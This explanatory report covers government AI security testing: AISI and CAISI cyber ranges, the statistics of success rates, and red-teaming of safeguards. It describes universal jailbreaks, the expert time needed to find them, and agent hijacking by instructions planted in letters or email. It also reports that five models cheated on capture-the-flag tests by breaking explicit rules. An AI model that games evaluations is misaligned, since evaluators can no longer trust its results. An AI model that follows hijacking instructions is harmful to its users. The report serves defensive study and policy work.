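# Security Experts in Government: Testing AI Systems and Shaping Information Security Policy

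## Why does a government need security experts for AI?

Several governments now employ people who know how to break into computer systems and have them work on artificial intelligence. These specialists test private companies' new AI models, often before their public release, and help write the rules for protecting the models from theft and everyone else from attackers who use AI. Their field is information security, or infosec, which means keeping systems and data safe from unauthorised access, change or disruption. Governments began doing this only a few years ago. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has a smaller counterpart, CAISI, in the Commerce Department.

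The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives ministers' reasons for testing AI models that companies already test themselves. Developers had no common standard for their tests, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Ministers also held that only governments could run some tests, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model gives real help with a chemical weapon, a tester has to know what real help would look like. Above all, ministers wanted to avoid being surprised. They did not make the institute a regulator, and it does not certify any model as safe.

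### A model arrives a month early

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2026) provides for a voluntary scheme in which companies can give federal agencies certain AI models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", which are those that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) finds to have passed a classified threshold of cyber capability.

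A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists mainly of its model weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, which a thief can copy like any other data. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explained that whoever steals the weights can run the model without paying for the training, and can then train it further until its good behaviour is gone. His explanation appears in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a collection of interviews from a charity that gives career advice.

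A model's good behaviour depends on safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Some are trained into the weights, such as a habit of refusing certain requests. Others run on the company's servers, such as filters on questions and answers or checks on who holds an account. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards on the servers.

The company in the example also sells its model as an AI agent, which plans a task and carries out the steps itself, for example by running commands or sending messages. An agent's mistakes can therefore directly affect the outside world. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

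Before the government's testers test the model, they need a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what the attackers want, what they can do and what must be protected. A criminal gang wants help breaking into computer systems and needs only an account. A foreign intelligence service may want the model's weights and may recruit a member of staff to get them. A filter that hinders the gang won't stop that staff member from stealing the weights, so the testers can't judge a defence until they have decided which attackers they are worried about.

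### Five jobs for security people

Testers want to know how much a model could help an attacker. They measure this with a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when it has every help to perform at its best. CAISI announced in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps because testers can't measure a model's ability to do a task if it refuses to try. To test hacking, they usually use a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming real systems.

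Building a range takes the same knowledge as defending a company. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI with Zero Energy, the range that two OpenAI models solved in late 2026, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. Even so, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Somebody had to notice this and work out how it affected the result, and a person who had never run a corporate network might well have missed it.

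Testing the safeguards is a separate job that requires a model with them switched on. Security experts call this red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. With an AI model, they mainly look for jailbreaks, inputs that get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The UK government said in 2023 that existing safeguards could not stop determined attackers, and it planned tests ranging from realistic attacks on a whole system to close study of single components. The government in the example needs these results alongside the capability scores, because the danger from a model that is good at hacking depends heavily on whether a criminal needs five minutes or five months to get past its safeguards.

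During that month, the government also holds material worth stealing. Its testers may have access to an unreleased model without safeguards, and by the end they have a written list of ways to defeat the safeguards on the public version. The executive order therefore makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Testers must also prevent an agent told to break into a simulated company from reaching a real one. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, now lists guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

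Once a model is on sale, a ministry might use it as an agent to sort incoming letters. This exposes the ministry to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it serves the attacker instead of its user. A letter might, for example, tell the agent to forward other people's files. Someone has to decide what the agent may open, whom it may write to and which actions need a human's approval. The stakes are higher on secret networks. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places experts in federal offices, mentions a new NSA and Cyber Command effort to study how leading commercial models could run safely on the most highly classified systems.

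The remaining job is to write rules that real attackers could not easily get around. If a law required developers to encrypt their weights and pass a yearly audit, a company could comply in full and still lose its weights to an employee who has legitimate access and copies the files to a personal account. Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote an earlier career review of information security for 80,000 Hours, warned of "security theatre", which results when organisations apply compliance standards without caring about real security. The best protection against it is to have someone look for ways an attacker could get around a draft rule before it becomes law.

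### The two halves of infosec policy

Infosec policy for AI consists of the rules and guidance that come out of such work. It has two aims, which people often confuse. One is to protect AI systems, including their weights, their training data and the agents that run on them. The other is to protect everything else, from hospitals to ministries, against attacks that use AI.

The US government pursued both in June 2026. A presidential memorandum on national security, issued alongside the executive order, assigned the NSA's AI Security Center to help willing companies protect their technology. Horizon says this could include joint red-team exercises, hardening data centres and help with vetting staff. The executive order dealt largely with ordinary networks. It told agencies to strengthen their own defences, and it set up a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and operators of critical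 infrastructure coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

After AISI published its Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, urged organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and disconnect old systems that nobody can maintain. He conceded that only the urgency of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Attacks on public bodies made that urgency clear that week. An AI-assisted attack had put some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*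 (2026) noted that the Canadian government and the European Commission had recently suffered separate, similar attacks.

The two aims depend on each other, because stolen weights give an attacker a capable model without filters. They can also conflict. Defenders want early access to the best models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and the executive order directs CISA, the agency that defends civilian federal networks, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models where appropriate. But each new user is another account for an attacker to hijack. Weighing that risk against the benefit requires someone who understands both how small organisations get hacked and what an attacker could do with the model.

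### Is the expertise really scarce?

In 2019, before nearly all of these institutions existed, Zabel and Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known argument that such experts are scarce and valuable. They expected states and other well-funded attackers to try to steal advanced AI. A successful theft could give malicious or careless people access to the most powerful systems, and could also make rival developers rush and skimp on safety. Skilled and experienced security teams might prevent this but were hard to hire. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a single full-time specialist since February 2018 without finding one.

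They gave several reasons for the failure. Candidates described a "seller's market" in which the best people could lead large teams for six- or seven-figure pay. The foundation offered an unusual job with less prestige, and it knew too little about security to judge applicants well. It was also wary of showing a newcomer exactly where sensitive systems were weak. A ministry hiring its first AI security specialist could face all of these difficulties.

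Zabel and Muehlhauser also estimated demand at roughly 3 to 15 security experts in roles devoted to reducing global catastrophic risks. They thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years, and considered more than 75 plausible. In March 2025, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 91 infosec jobs. That fits the direction of the forecast but does not confirm the number, since the board included junior posts and was not limited to catastrophic risks.

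Their essay was mainly about AI projects and charities, and mentioned agencies such as the NSA as possible places to train. *AI security*, a 2026 career review from 80,000 Hours, applies the argument to government. It argues that the people shaping AI policy often lack deep security expertise, and that few people can translate between the technical facts and the legal mechanisms. According to the review, security professionals can learn what they need to know about AI much faster than AI specialists can learn security.

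The organisations reporting this shortage all have a stake in it. Open Philanthropy was trying to hire, 80,000 Hours steers people towards these careers, and Horizon called the combination of AI and cyber skills "extremely scarce" in a post launching its own fellowship. Their first-hand knowledge of the market gives their claims some weight, but none of them compares the number of jobs with the number of people able to fill them.

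A reader of Bloomfield's review asked why not hire ordinary security professionals and explain to them what is special about the job. The reply was a story about a company with altruistic aims that had done this. Despite a clear briefing, its contractors wrote the kind of policy that helps a firm win customers, and warned staff not to be the reason for a lost sale. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that generally competent professionals can misunderstand the purpose of an unusual job, such as working with an unreleased model for a month.

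Governments can recruit scarce experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government on lower pay than industry offers. But experts may be of little use if nobody has to act on their findings. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described CAISI as a centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington whose findings nobody was obliged to heed.

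Test results that the 2026 review could not fully take into account complicate the argument for scarcity. The review stated that AI systems could not yet launch sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported two models doing so against a simulated network with no human defenders. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the fastest run through it took a little over five hours. If that pattern holds, skill at breaking in may become common while skill at designing a trustworthy test stays scarce. The argument would then still hold, but for a narrower group of people than it was meant to cover.

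### Where other experts matter more

Much of the work needs expertise outside security. A poor score in a capability evaluation may mean that the model is weak or that the testers set it up badly, and it takes machine-learning researchers to tell which. They know how to build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. AISI cautioned that better scaffolding could have improved even the Zero Energy results. Machine-learning researchers also lead the work on whether models behave as their developers intend. Security experts can help work out how to contain a model that does not, because they have long experience of planning for untrustworthy insiders.

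A good red-teamer may get a model to answer a forbidden question about a pathogen, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the answer would work. Answers about chemical weapons likewise need a chemist's judgment. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of CAISI under its newest name, lists both subjects alongside cybersecurity in the center's remit. Horizon expects that a leap in AI's biological abilities would involve a different set of American offices, and identifies the national laboratories as one of the few places in government with a large scientific staff.

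Lawyers determine what a government may demand. AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and the American order expressly rules out interpreting its pre-release scheme as a licensing requirement. A security specialist can explain which protections would stop a thief, but not whether the state can legally require them. Security specialists are most fully responsible for building the test network, keeping the test sealed and defending the government's own agents. Attacking safeguards and writing rules are shared work, and they go badly when either side does them alone.

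### The bodies that recur

- **AISI:** the UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests frontier models.
- **NCSC:** the UK National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending their networks.
- **CAISI:** the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and by October 2026 had the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
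- **The NSA's AI Security Center:** the unit of the US National Security Agency, which gathers signals intelligence and protects classified networks, that works with companies on securing AI.
- **CISA:** the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure.
- **The EU AI Office:** the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

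## How do governments measure what an AI system can do in a cyberattack?

Testers measure how dangerous an AI model could be in a cyberattack by giving it a target and seeing how far it gets. The main difficulties are choosing the target and interpreting the result. Britain's AISI has run such tests since 2023 and publishes much of its method. The American threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, so outsiders can follow the British work much more closely.

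AISI's best-documented test is The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete it.

### Which attacker should the test imitate?

In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with a foothold in the network, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. This leaves out the fake emails, stolen passwords and unpatched servers that attackers usually use to get in. The design is sensible for studying what happens after a break-in, which any large organisation has to expect sooner or later. But a model that can take over the whole network from that foothold may still be poor at breaking in, and a minister told only that it "took over a company" would not know this.

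Testers also have to decide whether the model works alone or helps a person. AISI's ranges test a model working alone. Help Net Security noted that AISI did not measure how much the models that solved its Zero Energy range could help a human attacker. A model that always gets stuck halfway might still save a skilled criminal several days on the part it can do, so a low score could falsely reassure a government that worries mainly about skilled gangs.

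It helps to define a dangerous result before testing, because otherwise people tend to decide what a score means after they have seen it. OpenAI has set such definitions for its own models. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A tester can build a test from that definition, with a well-defended target, no hints and no human help.

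### Single skills first

The smallest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model must find and use the weakness to read it. AISI has 96 of these tasks, covering skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). For comparisons over time, AISI uses 70 of them: 18 set at the level of people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 at the level of apprentices with roughly one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

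Security experts write the tasks and assign their difficulty levels, which are approximate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defined an apprentice as someone with less than a year's experience. Testers have to keep writing harder tasks, because a suite that every strong model solves can't be used to compare them. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

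Small differences between these scores deserve little attention. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's expert-level pass rates as 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That gap is smaller than the one between the two figures published for Mythos Preview, which may differ because the set of tasks had changed.

A model can have all of these skills and still fail at a real attack, which may take dozens of steps in the right order, on many machines, over several days. Testers need a cyber range to find out whether the model can combine the skills.

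### How The Last Ones works

The Last Ones has about 20 machines spread over four sections of a network, and the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must map the network, exploit vulnerable programs, steal credentials, move from one machine to the next and reverse-engineer software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. Experts placed the vulnerabilities so that exploiting each one gives access to the next.

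This makes it easy to see how far a model got, but if a model gets stuck on one step, its ability to do the later ones may go untested. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

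AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones. Times like this give people outside the field a scale they can understand, but they are partly guesswork. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its single-skill tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If the experts guess too high, the model looks more capable than it is. A task that takes a person a long time is also not necessarily hard for a model, and models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

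### Tools and a budget

In The Last Ones, the model's scaffolding is a simple program that lets it reason, run a command, read the output and repeat. The model also has Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with common hacking tools. When the record of its work grows too long for the model to process at once, the program condenses the earlier part.

When a model scores poorly, a security expert can read the logs to see whether it chose the wrong attack or chose the right one but could not carry it out, perhaps because a tool kept crashing.

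The testers also limit how much the model may read and write, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. With Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, AISI had already found that evaluators must allow many tokens to see what recent models can do. It later showed that raising the limit changes both how good the best models appear and how fast they seem to improve.

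A low token limit can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless. The right limit depends on what the attacker in the threat model could afford. AISI calculated that a full attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two earlier Anthropic models, so a gang hoping for a large ransom would probably spend more.

### Counting successes and partial progress

In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Across all ten, it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

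Partial scores are useful because they let testers see models getting closer to a full attack before any model completes one. But an average can hide large differences between attempts. If three attempts reached step 32 and the average of all ten was 22, the other seven averaged about 18, so most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts that finished. The steps also differ in difficulty and in the damage they do, so completing 22 steps doesn't amount to two-thirds of an attack. By step 22, a company might have lost anything from nothing of value to all its passwords.

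Evaluators have to check how a model achieved a success before they count it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that AISI examined five leading models for cheating in its capture-the-flag tasks and found that all five had tried it. They took shortcuts, used workarounds or did things that the rules explicitly prohibited. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, cheating in 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs).

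Security experts can help decide what counts as cheating. A model that finds an unplanned weakness in the simulated company may have earned its success, since criminals don't follow the intended route either. But if it found the flag in a file that the testing software had left behind, evaluators would learn nothing about the company's defences. Agents that act on systems outside the test are a different and more serious problem. The runs are far too long for people to read in full, and AISI has published a tool called Transect that helps evaluators find the passages they need to check.

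The report also has to include the exact version of the model. By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A reader who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" could have found two quite different results for it within a few weeks.

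### What can ten attempts show?

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos checkpoint was twice as good as the older one, or that GPT-5.5 and the older checkpoint were equally good.

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate, the share it would complete over a very long series, need not be 30%. A lucky model with a lower rate could produce the same result, and so could an unlucky one with a higher rate. A standard way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

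(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Intervals calculated like this contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval is roughly 11% to 60% for 3 of 10, and 31% to 83% for 6 of 10.

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
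| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The two Mythos intervals overlap a good deal. The two checkpoints had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, and if they were equally capable, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it is, but the results on The Last Ones aren't enough to show it. The tie between GPT-5.5 and the older checkpoint is just as uncertain, because one could easily be several times as reliable as the other.

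Still, one genuine success proves that a model can complete the range, which nobody could say of any model before April. Even the bottom of the interval may be bad news for a defender, because an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed doesn't need a reliable model. A model with a true success rate of 11% would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 69% of the time, and one with a rate of 30% would do so about 97% of the time.

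The interval reflects only chance variation between repeated attempts on this one network. A thousand attempts at The Last Ones would measure the model's success rate there very precisely, but testers would learn little about how it would do against a different company. To learn that, they need to test it on more ranges. More attempts on the same range are worthwhile when a decision depends on the exact rate. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues a test where the uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is already good enough.

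### Nobody was watching the network

AISI acknowledged in April that The Last Ones is easier than attacking a well-defended network. No one in the simulated company watches for intruders or removes them, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also said that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models, and it promised harder ones.

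Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December, addresses part of the objection. Its network has three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing a company's users and computers. One serves the company's offices, one its administrators and one its researchers. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers run endpoint protection, which is software that monitors for attacks. The model starts without a login and has to recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the main administrator's password for the research network. An attacker can use that hash to log in.

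AISI did not deliberately build a route to the goal into the range. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

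Small samples are much less of a problem here. The Wilson interval for 12 of 12 runs from 76% to 100%, and for 11 of 11 from 74% to 100%. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security also reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

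The remaining doubts are about the network. The misconfigured router put the models further inside it than AISI had intended. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards. A real company of this kind would probably also use cloud services, which the range does not have. The endpoint protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to anything it detected.

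Real networks are messy, which could make an attack harder or easier. An intruder may waste hours on dead ends, or may find a server that nobody has updated for years. Peter Haigh of the NCSC observed that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine reported. He said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

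The most important gap in AISI's published ranges is now the human response, which none of them has tested. Haigh expected such attacks to be detectable, but added that this helps only if the defenders react in time. A team might well stop an intruder that needs 15 hours if it reads its alerts within the hour, but might not if it leaves them over a weekend. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to start some attempts outside the network and others inside, which should at least show whether the models needed the head start of beginning inside.

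Tests on real systems can provide some of the missing evidence. Working with OpenAI, Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built on real systems. The model solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. AISI has also let several frontier models search for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. In two weeks, its staff and the models found several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise shows what models can do for defenders who help them, but an attacker would not have that help. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, which describes similar trials in government cyber defence, warns that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

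### How fast are models improving?

A single test measures what a model can do at one point in time, but officials who have to plan ahead also want to know how fast AI capabilities are improving. AISI tracks this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. It compares how long each task in its single-skill suite takes a human with how often the model succeeds, then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes of an expert's time. This applies to tasks that resemble those in the suite, with the model allowed 2.5 million tokens.

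AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The change raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Data from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software work, imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months, so AISI's faster estimate is not just a result of the tasks it chose.

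Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above the curve. At one doubling every 4.7 months, it would take almost two years to get from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours. The suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, and by May Mythos Preview was completing all six every time. (Sonnet 4.5 was not quite the best model of its day at hacking, so the comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat.)

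AISI nevertheless declined, with good reason, to call this a new trend. Two models released close together could mark the start of faster progress or a single jump before the old pace resumes. Models were also nearing the limit of what the suite could measure. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so a model that solves every task could have a horizon of 15 hours or 150. There are few human completion times for the six longest tasks, which makes the top of the scale the least certain.

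AISI keeps the token limit low, at 2.5 million, so that old and new models face the same conditions, and because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. But recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the limit understates the abilities of the models that officials most want to know about. The horizon is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to the longest attack that a well-funded group could carry out.

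The February estimate was fairly solid by comparison. When AISI left out any one model and fitted the curve again, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single model was therefore responsible for the trend up to then, but this doesn't mean the trend will last. The Zero Energy results from December suggest that progress did not slow after the spring, though AISI got them from a different kind of test, so they can't be used to extend the curve. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, capabilities in 2026 exceeded AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them during the year.

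### How long until anyone can download it?

The models that score highest on these tests are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. An open-weight model's weights are public, so an attacker can remove the safeguards without stealing the weights, and the developer can't withdraw the model. It therefore matters to defenders how long open-weight models take to match today's best closed ones.

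In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, AISI finds the closed model with a similar score and counts the months between the two releases. On the single-skill tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

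Results for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the second open-weight model in the comparison and also Chinese, depended heavily on the test. It matched Opus 4.5 on the single-skill tasks, which put it five months behind. On The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been a leader in hacking. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also could not tell why a model had stalled. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and got no further, either because the next step was too hard or because it could not keep a long plan together. A government worried about unskilled criminals who want a model to carry out the whole attack should probably still look at the ranges, since they are closer to that threat.

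AISI also found that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus. DeepSeek's model is much weaker on the range, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts could help if the model fails because of bad luck, but not if there is a step it can't do at all.

Both open-weight models in the July comparison matched closed models from before the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI said the comparison did not settle whether open-weight models would also catch up with that leap. Later that month, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

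In December Haigh predicted that open-weight models would probably match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the lag alone would give a date between January and March 2027. His wider window seems wise, because the lag was estimated from weaker models, and nobody has yet shown that open-weight developers can repeat the larger jumps as quickly.

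## How do government testers check a system's safeguards?

Government testers check safeguards by attacking them. They try to get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse, or to make an AI agent follow a stranger's instructions, and they record the work involved to estimate how much effort an attacker would need. They then report what they found to the developer and attack again after the repair to learn whether the developer can fix the weakness. This differs from a capability evaluation, in which testers help the model do its best and score the result.

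GPT-5.5, which did very well in AISI's hacking tests, had safeguards against malicious use. But Digital Watch reported that AISI's red-teamers found one jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, even when the model was working as an agent. Anyone who found it could have used the hacking abilities AISI had measured.

This was a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) distinguished such attacks from tricks that produce a single toxic reply. Testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks because someone with a harmful project needs many useful answers in a row.

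### What the developer lets testers see

What a test can establish depends on what the developer lets the testers see and switch off.

| What testers get | What they can conclude |
|---|---|
| The public product | If an attack works, outsiders could carry it out too. If it fails, testers often can't tell which protection stopped it. |
| Safeguards still in development | Testers find weaknesses while the developer can still change the design, but the released version may differ. |
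| The system with single protections switched off | Testers can see which protection does the work and whether the others would hold without it. |
| A model with its refusals removed | Testers learn how good the forbidden answers would be, and whether a jailbreak brings out the model's full ability. |
| Design documents and live readings from the filters | Testers find deeper weaknesses sooner, but an outsider would need longer to find the same ones. |
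| The model weights | Testers can check how cheaply an attacker could remove the trained refusals. |

OpenAI and Anthropic both helped government testers check their safeguards in 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, refine it against increasingly protected versions, and see how Anthropic's filters scored each attempt. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists similar help for UK AISI, including access to the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts for the tests.

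No real attacker has this kind of help. OpenAI pointed out that AISI therefore found some failures that a malicious user would have had much more trouble finding. Such a finding proves that a weakness exists, but it is poor evidence of how soon an attacker would find it.

Companies grant this access voluntarily. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But a company can still leave a government out of a release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although AISI had tested its predecessor. AISI could still find problems in a later test, but Anthropic could have changed the safeguards more easily before the release.

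### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measures the strength of safeguards mainly by how many hours of expert work it takes to break them. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, by trying to get them to help with biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took an expert 10 minutes on the older system and more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

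Part of the difference comes from the attacks that were available. The expert could use an already public weakness against the older system, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent finding it. AISI had to develop a new attack against the newer system. The defender still gains, because a criminal who can only copy published attacks would have got into the older system but probably not the newer one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. It also cautions that the test measures whether the model complied, not whether the answer was correct or whether a beginner could have used it.

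Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and other comparisons are less encouraging. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

AISI attributes these differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences. More capable models aren't automatically harder to attack. In data from a public red-teaming competition, models' scores on a standard capability test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI has seen the least progress with open-weight models, whose developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

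Davies himself called attack time "a pretty rough metric". Attackers learn, so a system that takes seven hours to break today may take one hour next year even if its safeguards are no weaker. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes it even harder to compare expert hours from different years.

### Making an agent obey a stranger

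CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces agent hijacking to the way developers build agents. The model usually receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single input, so it can't reliably distinguish a command from a sentence in somebody's email.

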